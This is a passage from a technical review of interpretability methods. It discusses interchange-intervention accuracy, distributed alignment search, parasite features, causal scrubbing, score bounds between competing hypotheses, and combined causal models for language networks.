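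The same thing happens when a model recalls facts. There, a swap along one direction is roughly equivalent to a small edit of a weight matrix. This may explain why researchers could edit facts in layers that don't seem to store them.

Makelov and colleagues don't reject DAS. In the Mary-and-John task, they also found a direction for the same position information, and further experiments on how the network uses it supported the finding. They argue that the illusion is less likely in the residual stream than inside an MLP block.

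### The reply to the illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues published a reply in 2024. According to *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), they argued that a genuine representation may lie partly along directions that later layers ignore, so having such a component doesn't alone make a subspace an illusion.

Suppose instead that the second component outputs (1, 1) for "true" and (−1, −1) for "false", and later layers still read only y. Its activations vary along the diagonal, so the diagonal would be the correct direction for DAS to pick, even though its x component has no effect on later layers.

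In this version, unlike the first, copying y alone or the whole component also changes the answer. So a researcher can often tell the cases apart by removing the disconnected part of the direction or by swapping the whole component.

The meaning of the first version is still open to dispute. Let u = x + y and w = x − y. Later layers read 2y, which equals u − w. On ordinary inputs u and w both equal m, so they cancel. One could therefore say that the component holds two real copies of the answer with opposite effects, and that the swap stops them from cancelling. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that this description is mathematically equivalent to theirs. They find it implausible as a general account because their results suggest that almost every MLP layer between two communicating components would contain such a pair.

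Either way, the diagonal can control the answer, but the component as a whole doesn't contribute to it on ordinary inputs. A hypothesis about how the network normally gets its answer needs evidence that the component contributes on those inputs, which IIA for a learned direction doesn't provide.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

DAS allows only rotations of the hidden vector. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't impose this limit, and a network could in principle represent a variable in a more complicated way. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) examines what happens if the alignment can be any invertible function φ. To make a swap, we apply φ to the hidden vector h, replace some coordinates of φ(h) with those from the source, and apply φ⁻¹ to the result.

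They proved that some such alignment matches any network perfectly to any algorithm, under assumptions that they consider reasonable. Two of these concern the network's layers:

- **Input-injectivity:** different inputs give different activations.
- **Output-surjectivity:** later layers can produce any output if they receive a suitable activation.

Their set-up also fixes how inputs and outputs correspond, so the algorithm and the network must give the same answers when nobody intervenes.

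The false rival hypothesis for the logic network shows why this works. Under this hypothesis, the network computes Q = o1 OR o3 and R = o2 OR o3, then outputs Q AND R. Suppose a layer has a different activation for each of the eight inputs. We define φ to translate each activation into Q, R and a label for the input.

Now we copy Q from TTF into FTF, which gives Q = T and R = T with the label FTF. No real input has this combination, because Q is false for FTF, so we can choose which activation it translates back to. We choose one that makes the later layers output "true", as the rival predicts. If we do this for every impossible combination, the rival scores 64 out of 64 instead of 44, but φ is then little more than a lookup table containing the rival's answers.

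This problem usually arises in a full layer of a language model, but it doesn't arise at the one-bit site in the earlier example, because different inputs share the same activation there.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues then tested how easily training finds such alignments. In the equality task from the original DAS experiments, non-linear alignments reached an IIA of over 80% on untrained networks. Rotations had stayed at chance on small untrained networks. The original experiments had also found the first layer of trained networks easier to match than later layers, but this difference vanished with the more powerful alignments.

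They also used Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes with copies saved throughout training. On the Mary-and-John task, alignments for randomly initialised models reached an IIA of 100%. The smallest trained models, which can't do the task, could also be aligned with the algorithm. This is presumably because a swap can insert an activation that triggers the right name, even if the model would never produce that activation itself.

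As training progressed, simpler alignments were enough for a perfect score, so the complexity of the alignment seems to be some evidence of what a network has learned. But there is no agreed way to weigh complexity against accuracy, which is the dilemma in the paper's title.

### Should alignments be linear?

The obvious response is to allow only linear alignments, for which the 2025 theorem doesn't hold. This is reasonable if networks linearly represent the variables they use. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, wrote that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, though they mentioned a clear case in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols.

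Sutter, Minder and colleagues disagree, citing several studies as strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. The two positions don't quite contradict each other, since a network may encode information that it never uses as a variable. But if some variables are non-linear, a linear search will miss them, and the resulting low score will make a true hypothesis look false.

The same question arises in neuroscience. Researchers there commonly fit linear maps between brain activity and computational models, and they also disagree about whether such maps are too permissive or too restrictive.

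### Parasite features

A linear alignment can still make a model appear to use a variable that it doesn't use. Sutter, Yao and colleagues begin with a thought experiment about a language model that matches verbs to their subjects correctly. They add one neuron that records whether the subject is masculine (−1) or feminine (+1) and connect it to nothing, so the model's behaviour can't change. But an alignment that mixes this neuron with the direction that controls singular and plural verbs can make gender appear to determine the verb, so that "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are".

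They call the result a parasite feature. It combines a discriminative direction, which separates the inputs into two groups, with a steering direction, which changes the output. The model doesn't connect the two directions, but unlike in the dormant-pathway illusion, it may use both for other purposes.

In an invertible linear alignment that swaps one coordinate, the new hidden vector is

h = h_b + [r · (h_s − h_b)] w,

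with h_b and h_s as in the DAS formula. The direction r determines what we read from the two inputs, and w determines what we write. In a rotation, r and w are the same. A general linear alignment allows them to differ, and it can also amplify the change.

A simplified model adds two-digit numbers. At one layer, it computes a number d, which is 1 if the last digits produce a carry and −1 if they don't, but the model never uses d. Another number, s, is 0 on ordinary inputs. If s rises above 1.5, the answer goes up by 10, and if it falls below −1.5, the answer goes down by 10. We read d on two inputs and write the difference into both d and s.

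If the base is 27 + 64, which has a carry, and the source is 18 + 11, which doesn't, the difference in d is −2. So s becomes −2 and the answer falls from 91 to 81, as an algorithm with a carry variable predicts. The reverse swap raises the answer from 29 to 39, and a swap between two inputs that both have a carry changes nothing. The IIA is 100%, although this model doesn't use d. A rotation would fail because it can move s by at most 1.

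Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that such an alignment exists whenever the groups are far enough apart along the discriminative direction relative to the spread within each group and the distance to the steering thresholds. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

They then looked for parasite features in trained models, using a rotation followed by a linear stretch of only two coordinates. In Llama-3.1-8B, rotations had failed to locate the carry variable, but the slightly more flexible alignment succeeded on held-out additions. Several results suggest that it had found a parasite:

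- **Nonsense variants.** The researchers retrained the alignment so that a change in the carry would change the answer by 1, 2 or any other number up to 9, instead of 10. Every version had an IIA of at least 96.6%, though no sensible method of addition works like this.
- **Ablation.** The model answers 99.1% of these additions correctly. Removing the two learned dimensions lowered this to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1% on average. Other components may compensate for what is missing, so this is not conclusive.
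- **Geometry.** The researchers placed activations at points all over the two-dimensional space and recorded the answers. The carry separated ordinary inputs in one direction, and the answer changed along the perpendicular direction. For a feature that models do use, the number of a sentence's subject, the inputs already lay in the regions that produced the matching verbs.

The nonsense variants are the most persuasive of these results because they show that the alignment would have succeeded whatever role the carry had in the hypothesis.

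Testing on held-out words doesn't expose parasites either. In a test with short reviews, the team trained an alignment to make the topic of a sentence (food or entertainment) control whether Llama called it positive or negative. Swaps between topics made the intended label about 37 times more likely relative to the other on nouns and adjectives that weren't in the training pairs.

Calling a feature parasitic requires knowing that the model doesn't connect the two directions. Sutter, Yao and colleagues admit that this is hard to define and give only conditions they think are sufficient. Finding a parasitic feature also doesn't prove that the real variable is absent, since Llama might represent the carry elsewhere or non-linearly.

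### Testing the metrics on known answers

We rarely know the true explanation of a trained network, so we can't easily check how often a metric gives a high score to a wrong one. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) built ten systems whose explanations they knew, including a two-bit adder, a simulated gas, a 1970s microprocessor and a small transformer compiled with Tracr. For each system they wrote a high-level model and an alignment by hand, then made false versions, for example by replacing an XOR with an OR.

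One study compared over thirty metrics, normalising their scores so that 0 meant no error. To pass, a metric had to give a true explanation at most 0.10 and a false one at least 0.15. Metrics based on interventions separated true explanations from false ones most reliably. Those that compare only outputs, statistical patterns or the information in activations often accepted false explanations or rejected true ones.

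The researchers also proposed a metric of their own, the Causal Abstraction Error (CAE). It averages the error over interventions on one or more variables, and it also adds noise to the variables that the hypothesis leaves out. Six smaller experiments each contain one subtle mistake:

| Mistake in the hypothesis | IIA | CAE without the noise test | CAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omits a variable that scales the output | missed | missed | found |
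| Omits a backup path | missed | missed | found |
| Wrong intermediate value, corrected later | missed | found | found |
| Invents an intermediate step | found | found | found |
| Wrong only for a value that never occurs naturally | found | found | found |
| Treats a real intermediate step as a side effect | missed | found | found |

The difference can be large. In the first experiment, CAE was close to 1 with the noise test and close to 0 without it.

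IIA's result of two out of six needs careful interpretation, however. In the third experiment, the system computes m = 2x and then m + 3, while the hypothesis has m = 3x and then (2/3)m + 3. These are the same algorithm with m in different units, so whether the hypothesis should fail IIA depends on whether the units are part of its claim. The last two rows also suggest that the benchmark's version of IIA differs from the usual one. IIA as defined earlier should miss the fifth mistake, because ordinary swaps never produce a value that doesn't occur naturally. It should detect the sixth, because copying the intermediate step changes the system's output but not the hypothesis's prediction.

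The benchmark's systems also differ considerably from the networks in the rest of this section. The only neural network among them is the compiled transformer, and at most two of the ten main systems have any left-out variables for the noise test to disturb. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that CAE tests a supplied alignment and doesn't prevent someone from contriving one to pass.

### What a high score still rules out

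Suppose a researcher uses a linear alignment and gets a high IIA on pairs not used in training, including many where the swap should change the answer. The alignment probably didn't just fit the training pairs by chance. The score also shows that activations at the site vary with the proposed variable, and that changing them along the learned direction can control the output. It counts against any rival hypothesis that predicts different answers for the same swaps.

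The more tests a hypothesis passes without a failure, the rarer its remaining errors are likely to be. If it passes 1,000 independent tests, we can be 95% confident that it fails on less than 0.3% of such swaps. We would need 299 tests to have a 95% chance of catching an error that occurs on 1% of swaps.

None of this shows that the network uses the variable when nobody intervenes. To test that, a researcher can swap or ablate the whole component, check where ordinary activations lie, and perturb the parts the hypothesis leaves out. They can also train the same kind of alignment on hypotheses that are surely false. In Llama, an IIA of 97% for the carry would be weak evidence, because the nonsense variants scored about as high.

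## What do two high scores imply about each other?

Suppose hypotheses A and B have interchange-intervention accuracies of 80% and 75% on the same input pairs. We can use these averages to bound how often both hypotheses succeed. Both succeeding doesn't mean that they agree, because they may predict the results of different interventions.

### How often both succeed

Let j be the share of input pairs on which both hypotheses are right. The other three shares follow from the totals:

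| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A right** | j | 80% − j | 80% |
| **A wrong** | 75% − j | j − 55% | 20% |
| **Total** | 75% | 25% | 100% |

No share can be negative. The bottom-right cell therefore requires j to be at least 55%, and the cell to its left requires j to be at most 75%. For any two scores a and b, the same reasoning gives

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ j ≤ min(a, b).

The lower limit is easier to see from the failures. A fails on 20% of pairs and B on 25%, so at most 45% of pairs have a failure, and both succeed on the remaining 55% or more. Where j falls in this range depends on how much the failures coincide:

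| | Both right | Only A | Only B | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures never coincide | 55% | 25% | 20% | 0% |
| Failures are independent | 60% | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| B fails wherever A fails | 75% | 5% | 0% | 20% |

In the first row, at least one hypothesis is right on each pair. In the last row, B is right only on pairs where A is also right.

The lower limit on how often both hypotheses succeed is only useful when both scores are high. Two hypotheses that each score 95% must succeed together on at least 90% of pairs, but two that each score 50% may never succeed together. The limit also weakens as we add hypotheses, because the failures add up. Three hypotheses that each score 80% must all succeed on at least 40% of pairs, but with five there is no guarantee that they all succeed on any pair.

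These limits require both scores to come from the same pairs. If they come from separate samples of the same kind of pair, the limits hold for the underlying averages, so we have to allow for sampling error. A margin of 6 points on each score lowers the floor from 55% to 43%. If one score comes from addition problems and the other from questions about months, the limits don't apply.

Shared successes aren't evidence that either hypothesis is true. In the 64-pair example, the false rival was right on 44 pairs and the prediction that swaps change nothing was right on 52. Given those totals, they had to share between 32 and 44 successes. They shared 40, all on pairs where the swap left the answer unchanged.

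### Predictions for the same intervention

Suppose A and B both predict what happens when we copy the same activation from source to base. If both are right, they made the same prediction. If only one is right, their predictions differed. If both are wrong, they made the same prediction if only two answers are possible, but with more answers their predictions may differ.

They therefore agree on at least j of the interventions, and on at most 1 − (a + b − 2j), since a + b − 2j is the share on which exactly one is right. Putting in the smallest and largest possible values of j gives

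a + b − 1 ≤ agreement ≤ 1 − |a − b|.

For scores of 80% and 75%, the predictions agree on between 55% and 95% of interventions. (If a + b is less than 1, the lower limit is zero.)

The upper limit means that two hypotheses with different scores on the same interventions must conflict on at least one of them. A and B conflict on at least 5%, but we can't tell from the averages which interventions those are. A researcher who wants to separate the rivals needs to find them. Two hypotheses with equal scores may agree completely, but if both score 80%, they may also conflict on up to 40% of interventions.

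Two perfect scores guarantee agreement only on what the researcher tested. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, a study of the method on small computations with known answers, includes a graph that takes two digits from 1 to 9 and checks whether 1/x0 < 1/x1. Both the correct description and the hypothesis that the graph checks whether x0 > x1 pass causal scrubbing perfectly. The two conditions are equivalent for positive numbers, but when x0 = −2 and x1 = 3, only 1/x0 < 1/x1 is true.

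### Predictions for different interventions

Hypotheses about different sites can make different predictions without conflicting. For example, in the idealised logic network, one true hypothesis is that an early site holds o1 AND o2, and another is that a later site holds the final answer y. Both have an IIA of 100%.

Suppose the base is FFF and the source is FFT. If we swap the early site, the network should still answer "false", because o1 AND o2 is false in both inputs. If we swap the later site, it should answer "true", because y is true in the source. Both predictions are correct, since they describe different experiments. The two hypotheses predict different answers for 24 of the 64 pairs. The formula for joint success still holds, because both hypotheses succeed on every pair, but the formula for agreement doesn't apply.

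Hypotheses about the same layer can also involve different interventions, because distributed alignment search learns a separate set of directions to swap along for each hypothesis. Two high scores in one layer may mean that the layer holds both variables, or that one alignment is misleading in one of the ways the previous section described.

### Why recovered losses permit no such bounds

The limits on joint success work because each test counts as either a success or a failure. Loss recovered compares average losses instead.

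Consider a dataset of four examples. The intact network has a loss of 2 on each, and shuffling the labels raises the average to 4. Three hypotheses give these losses after scrubbing:

| Example | Intact network | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B | Hypothesis C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| Average | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Loss recovered | | 100% | 100% | 0% |

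Let's say a hypothesis succeeds on an example when scrubbing leaves the loss on that example unchanged. Neither A nor B succeeds on any of the four examples, but if the percentages were shares of successes, both would have to succeed on all four. Even if we also count improvements as successes, A succeeds only on the first two examples and B only on the last two.

The upper limit also fails. C recovers none of the loss but succeeds on three out of four examples. A second hypothesis with the same loss on each example would succeed on the same three, even though the smaller of the two scores is 0%.

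If a network makes no errors, the cancellation in columns A and B can't occur, and loss recovered can then rank hypotheses well. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* tested this on a graph that adds four digits in the order ((x0 + x1) + x2) + x3, using all 24 possible orders as hypotheses. Exchanging x0 and x1 made no difference, as it should, and the loss rose as the hypotheses got more of the additions wrong. But we can't infer from a good ranking how many examples two hypotheses have in common, because a hypothesis that recovers 80% of the loss may damage every example a little or a few examples a lot.

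A commenter on that study suggested taking the absolute value of each example's change in loss before averaging, which would restore a limited guarantee. Suppose the average absolute change is 0.20 for one hypothesis and 0.25 for another. The first can change the loss by 1 or more on at most 20% of examples, and the second on at most 25%, so both changes are smaller than 1 on at least 55% of examples.

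Recovered losses don't add up, either. In the logic network, the claim that only the o3 path matters recovers 60% of the loss. The claim that only the site with o1 AND o2 matters recovers 20%:

- In two of the eight inputs, o1 AND o2 is true, so the network still answers correctly.
- In the other six, the answer depends on a randomly drawn value of o3 and is wrong half the time.
- The error rate is therefore 37.5%, compared with 46.9% for shuffled labels.

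The two scores sum to 80%, but the hypothesis that describes both parts correctly recovers 100%. The site and the o3 path work together, so testing each part alone misses some of what they contribute.

Two hypotheses that score high separately can also score low when combined. Suppose a network stores a yes-or-no answer in three places and outputs the majority. The hypothesis that the first copy doesn't matter recovers 100% of the loss, as does the hypothesis that the third copy doesn't matter. If we combine the hypotheses and resample both copies from the same random input, those two copies always agree, so they determine the output. When "yes" and "no" are equally common, the combined hypothesis recovers 0%.

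If two circuits each answer 87% of prompts correctly, there must be at least 74% of prompts that both answer correctly. We can't draw that conclusion if 87% is each circuit's faithfulness, measured as a ratio of average logit differences.

### Comparing two hypotheses on the same items

To find out whether A really does better than B, a researcher can score both on the same items and analyse the differences. This is a paired comparison. For each item, the difference D is 1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 otherwise. The average of D is a − b, and its approximate 95% margin is

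1.96 × √( (c − (a − b)²) / n ),

where c is the share of items on which exactly one hypothesis is right and n is the number of items. Items on which both succeed or both fail don't help to decide which hypothesis is ahead.

Here are the three cases from the start of the section again, for 500 input pairs:

| | Only A right | Only B right | Difference and margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| B fails wherever A fails | 25 | 0 | 5 ± 1.9 points |
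| Failures are independent | 100 | 75 | 5 ± 5.2 points |
| Failures never coincide | 125 | 100 | 5 ± 5.9 points |

The scores are 80% and 75% in all three cases, but A's lead is clearly more than luck only in the first. If we had tested each hypothesis on its own sample of 500 pairs, the margin of error would have been 5.2 points in every case. Testing both hypotheses on the same sample therefore narrows the margin of error a lot when they tend to fail on the same items, but can widen it slightly when they fail on different ones.

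The benefit also depends on the type of interval. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of possible results, which is twice as wide for D (−1 to 1) as for a single score. The betting intervals that Asiaee uses do benefit from a lower variance.

For causal scrubbing, the natural item is the reference input. A researcher can scrub the network under each hypothesis, subtract one loss from the other on each reference input, and average the differences. The two runs will usually use different swaps, because each hypothesis permits its own set.

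A paired comparison shows which hypothesis scores higher on average, but two hypotheses with equal scores may still succeed on different items. For example, each might be right alone on a quarter of them. It is therefore better to report four counts: the items where both hypotheses are right, where only the first is, where only the second is, and where neither is. Readers can use these to calculate both scores, their difference and the share of joint successes.

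### When two interpretations are equivalent

Two hypotheses may also score equally well because they describe the same algorithm in different ways. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a formal criterion for when two descriptions are equivalent. They call a high-level causal model of a network an interpretation, and a network that fits it an implementation. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have exactly the same implementations.

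To allow for approximate equivalence, they measure the distance between the two sets of implementations. If S₁ and S₂ are the sets, then

d(S₁, S₂) = the larger of (the greatest distance from a member of S₁ to S₂) and (the greatest distance from a member of S₂ to S₁).

The Hausdorff distance between two sets of implementations is the largest distance from any member of either set to the nearest member of the other. The distance between two individual implementations depends on how much their activations differ on the task. If we represent implementations as points on a line, with S₁ = {0, 1} and S₂ = {0, 1, 5}, the Hausdorff distance is 4, because the point 5 is 4 away from the nearest member of S₁. The two points that the sets share don't reduce it.

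By this standard, two perfect scores on one network are weak evidence of equivalence, because they show at most that the network belongs to both sets. Sun and Toneva prove that any two circuits with the same outputs are both abstractions of a network that runs them in parallel and averages their results. However, the proof covers only interventions on inputs and outputs. A swap inside one circuit would change only one of the two averaged results, so an IIA test could still give a low score.

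Equivalence also depends on how strictly we define an implementation. If we tolerate large enough errors, every network implements every interpretation, so all interpretations are equivalent. Unrestricted alignments have a similar effect, for the reasons given in the previous section.

Nobody can list all the implementations of an interpretation, so Sun and Toneva developed a test that compares two networks without first interpreting them:

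1. Make variants of each network by changing components that don't affect its behaviour on the task.
2. Measure how well a linear map can convert the activations of one variant into those of another.
3. Find p₁, the probability that a variant of the first network is closer to another variant of the same network than to a variant of the second. Find p₂ in the same way, starting from the second network.
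4. Calculate the congruity, which is 1 − |p₁ + p₂ − 1|.

If the two sets of variants are indistinguishable, both probabilities are 1/2 and the congruity is 1. If every variant is closer to its own set than to the other, both probabilities are 1 and the congruity is 0.

The formula can also give 1 for sets that are easy to tell apart. Suppose the first network's variants all sit at the centre of a triangle and the second's sit at different corners. Each corner is closer to the centre than to another corner, so p₁ is 1, p₂ is 0 and the congruity is 1. Reporting the two probabilities separately would be safer.

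The first experiment used a task with known algorithms, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Sun and Toneva wrote six programs for it, four that sort the list first and two that look for duplicates by counting or comparing. They turned each program into 100 transformers of various sizes. All were at least 96% accurate, so accuracy alone would not have shown which networks used similar algorithms. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms, but only 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups.

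They then applied the test to the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters. Earlier studies had found similar circuits within each family but different ones across families. Average congruity was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but 0.13 between families. This fits the earlier findings, but the two families also differ in training data and architecture, which could make their activations less alike even if they used the same algorithm. Two of the smaller Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and the researchers could only guess why.

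Intermediate values are hard to interpret here too. When Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2's ordinary next-word prediction with its part-of-speech labeling, the congruity was 0.48, higher than between two different ways of sorting a list. It was higher still for closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation, as they had expected, since predicting these depends mostly on grammar.

They also prove that similar activations imply similar interpretations, but only up to a limit:

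d(S₁, S₂) ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + d_repr + error terms.

Here d_repr is the distance between the two networks' activations, and κ₁ and κ₂ are the diameters of the two sets. A set's diameter is the greatest distance between any two implementations of the same interpretation. A vague interpretation has many dissimilar implementations and therefore a large diameter. The bound then allows the two networks' interpretations to be far apart even if their activations are identical.

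## Do two hypotheses succeed on the same inputs?

Average scores only limit how often two hypotheses can succeed together. To see where each succeeds, researchers record the result of every swap and look for groups of inputs within which a hypothesis works.

### A graph of successes

The false rival for the logic network, that the site holds o1 OR o3, was right on 44 of the 64 swaps. Any two different inputs give two of these swaps, because either can be the base. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger record the results in an evaluation graph. Each input is a node. The edge between two inputs has a weight of 1 if both swaps go as predicted, ½ if only one does, and 0 if neither does. For the false rival, the weights are:

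| | FFT | FTF | FTT | TFF | TFT | TTF | TTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FFF** | ½ | 1 | ½ | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| **FFT** | | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| **FTF** | | | 0 | ½ | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| **FTT** | | | | 1 | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| **TFF** | | | | | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| **TFT** | | | | | | ½ | 1 |
| **TTF** | | | | | | | 1 |

The weights add up to 18 out of a possible 28, so the IIA is 64%. (The earlier figure of 69% included swaps of an input with itself, which always succeed.)

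Li and colleagues use a stricter version, the interchangeability graph, which connects two inputs only if the swap succeeds in both directions. Here the graph has 13 of the 28 possible edges, a density of 46%. Density is never higher than IIA, because a pair that succeeds in only one direction counts as half a success for IIA but adds nothing to the density.

A clique is a set of inputs in which every pair is connected, so it is one of the error-free sets that early work looked for. The rival's largest cliques have four inputs, and there are two of them. Both contain FFT, FTT and TFT, and the fourth member is either TTT or TFF. No clique can contain both TTT and TFF, because one of the swaps between them fails. An input may therefore succeed with some partners and fail with others, so we can't sort inputs into those that a hypothesis explains and those that it doesn't.

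Neither the first clique nor the second is evidence for the rival hypothesis. In the first, discussed earlier, o3 is always true and no swap changes the network's answer. In the second, o1 AND o2 is always false, so a swap replaces "false" with "false".

### Dividing the inputs between hypotheses

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger wanted to explain the partial scores from their three-number addition task, which has 1,000 inputs because each number runs from 1 to 10. Besides X + Y and the full sum, they tested the hypotheses that a layer holds Y + Z, X + Z or just one of the numbers.

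Between layers 4 and 11, every hypothesis except the trivial one (the complete sum) was only partly accurate, but X + Y did better than the other two partial sums. The researchers think this is because GPT-2 processes tokens from left to right, so when it processes Y, it can use X but not Z.

One explanation for a partial score is that the network is at different stages of the calculation for different inputs. A combined causal model can express this by dividing the inputs into groups and assigning each group to one of the simpler models. For example, a combined model could add X and Y first if X is at most 3, add Y and Z first if X is 4, 5 or 6, and leave the intermediate steps unspecified if X is larger. For each input, the variables of the models that don't apply get a null value.

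In practice, they don't choose a rule like this in advance. A greedy algorithm finds the groups from the evaluation graphs:

1. For each hypothesis, sort the inputs from the best connected to the worst.
2. Add inputs to a group in that order, as long as the average edge weight within the group stays at or above a chosen threshold.
3. Assign the largest group to its hypothesis, remove those inputs, and repeat with the rest.
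4. Leave any remaining inputs to the trivial model.

The appendix gives an example with eight inputs, two hypotheses and a threshold of 0.4. The first hypothesis has an IIA of 8/28, or 29%, over all eight inputs, but the algorithm finds five inputs among which the hypothesis reaches 45%. The second hypothesis has no successes among the other three inputs. The combined model therefore has a strength (the share of inputs not left to the trivial model) of 5/8.

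Lowering the threshold usually raises the strength, so accepting lower accuracy lets a hypothesis cover more inputs. In layer 7 of the addition network, combined models covered more inputs than single ones at thresholds from 0.9 to 1, but the difference was small at 0.8.

The second task was to evaluate logical expressions such as NOT (NOT True AND False). Each of the three operator slots contains either NOT or an operator that does nothing. With AND or OR in the middle and two truth values, this makes 64 inputs. At layer 10 and a threshold of 1, the results included:

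| What the layer holds | Inputs covered |
|---|---|
| A single variable from the combinations below | 50% or less |
| The first truth value or its operator for some inputs, and the result of applying that operator for others | 75% |
| The first truth value's operator for some inputs, and for others the first truth value after both its own operator and the outer one | 88% |

The last of these variables belongs to the algorithm that applies the outer operator to each term first, following De Morgan's laws.

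The improvement from under half to 88% is less impressive than it looks, because a combined model gets one group for each of its hypotheses and the second group can only add to what the first covers. A fairer comparison would also give the single hypothesis two groups.

Adding a second group can double a hypothesis's coverage even when the hypothesis is false. Suppose a researcher claims that a site holds a true-or-false variable, but the site has no effect on the output. The inputs for which the variable is true form one group, and the rest form another. The hypothesis correctly predicts that swaps within each group won't change the output, because no swap at this site can. If the variable is true for half the inputs, one group covers 50% of them and the two groups together cover 100%, without any errors.

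Also, the threshold applies only to swaps within a group. The 88% is 56 of the 64 inputs, and neither group can be much larger than half of those, since each hypothesis alone covers fewer than 32. Fewer than 40% of all ordered pairs therefore have both inputs in the same group. The combined model makes no usable prediction for a swap between groups, because the variable we would copy is null on the source input.

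### What an accuracy of 0.78 concealed

Li and colleagues used groups to improve the crude hypothesis from their logic task, that a single location holds the final answer, y = (o1 AND o2) OR o3. This hypothesis had an IIA of about 0.78.

They kept only inputs that the network answers correctly, tested swaps between all pairs in a sample, and drew the interchangeability graph. Because finding the largest clique in a big graph is impractical, and a few chance failures can split a clique, they looked for groups with at least 98% of the possible edges. They started from each of the ten best-connected inputs and repeatedly added the input that kept the density highest. They then removed the largest group and could repeat the search on the remaining inputs.

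The inputs split according to whether o1 AND o2 was true. Swaps within each group usually succeeded, and swaps between the groups usually failed. A separate search had found o3 at the same location, which explains the pattern. If the location holds only o3, a swap there gives the answer (o1 AND o2)(base) OR o3(source), while the crude hypothesis predicts y(source). Over the 64 pairs in our small version of the task, this gives:

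| Base and source | Pairs | Successes | Pairs where the hypothesis predicts a changed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 AND o2 false in both | 36 | 36 | 18 |
| o1 AND o2 true in both | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| One of each | 24 | 12 | 12 |

The total is 52 out of 64, or 81%, close to the observed 0.78. So the crude hypothesis failed systematically. It works when o1 AND o2 is false, because y then equals o3.

Li and colleagues next treated o1 AND o2 as a separate variable. They found it almost perfectly represented at one location and partly represented at an earlier position and layer. They then grouped the inputs by their results at the earlier location. In the main group, o1 was false for every input, and the earlier location turned out to represent o1. They concluded that the network computes (o1 AND o2) OR o3 rather than the equivalent formula (o1 OR o3) AND (o2 OR o3).

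These groups don't support that conclusion equally. In the first round, the larger group is good evidence about the location because half of its swaps should change the answer. In the smaller group, y is true for every member, so no swap should change the answer and the group is not good evidence. In the second round, o1 is false throughout the main group, so o1 AND o2 is also false, and the hypothesis again predicts no changes.

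The best evidence for the formula is the near-perfect score for o1 AND o2 over all inputs. The published searches cover o1, o2, o3 and o1 AND o2. The same search for o1 OR o3 would have tested the rival formula directly.

### Several mechanisms on the same input

A combined causal model of the kind described so far uses one hypothesis per input, but a network may use several mechanisms at once. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied how language models keep track of which things go together in a text. A typical prompt lists what several people love, then asks about one of them:

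| Place in the list | Base | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann – ale | Joe – ale |
| 2 | Joe – jam | Ann – pie |
| 3 | Pete – pie | Pete – jam |
| 4 | Tim – tea | Tim – tea |
| **Question about** | Tim | Ann |

The researchers copy the residual stream at the last token from source to base, at a layer where the model has worked out which item it needs but hasn't yet retrieved it. They designed the pair so that three possible mechanisms lead to different answers:

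- With a **positional** mechanism, the copied activation means "the second pair", so the model answers "jam".
- With a **lexical** mechanism, it means "the pair with Ann", so the model answers "ale".
- With a **reflexive** mechanism, it points directly to the word "pie", so the model answers "pie".

If the copied activation has no effect, the answer is still "tea".

The reflexive mechanism is useful because a transformer can only look back at earlier tokens. If the question is "Who loves tea?", the answer "Tim" comes before "tea" in the list, so the model can't store information about tea at the word "Tim", but it can store a pointer to "Tim" at the word "tea" and follow it later.

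An answer of "pie" might also mean that the researchers had copied the finished answer instead of a pointer. To check this, they changed the source so that Ann loves cod, which doesn't appear in the base. If they had copied the answer, the model should have said "cod", but it didn't. It did say "cod" when they made the swap one layer later, after retrieval, so the model wasn't just avoiding words missing from the prompt.

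Earlier studies, which used lists of two or three groups, had mostly supported the positional mechanism. With 20 groups, Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that it dominated only near the start and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for about 20% of the answers. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms accounted for many of the rest. Most of the answers that matched none of the three mechanisms came from places close to the one the positional mechanism predicted. The pattern held in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

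To describe how the mechanisms work together, they gave each place i in the list a score:

Y_i = w_pos · N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_lex[i_L] · 1[i = i_L] + w_ref[i_R] · 1[i = i_R].

Here i_P, i_L and i_R are the places that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. N is a bell curve centred on i_P. Its width σ depends on i_P, so the positional signal can be sharp at the ends of the list and blurred in the middle. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms each add to the score of a single place. The scores are then converted into probabilities.

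They measured the fit by Jensen–Shannon similarity, which is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predicted and actual probabilities. For Gemma-2-2B and prompts about musicians, the results depended on which of the three items in a group the question asked for:

| Model of the mechanisms | First item | Second item | Third item |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
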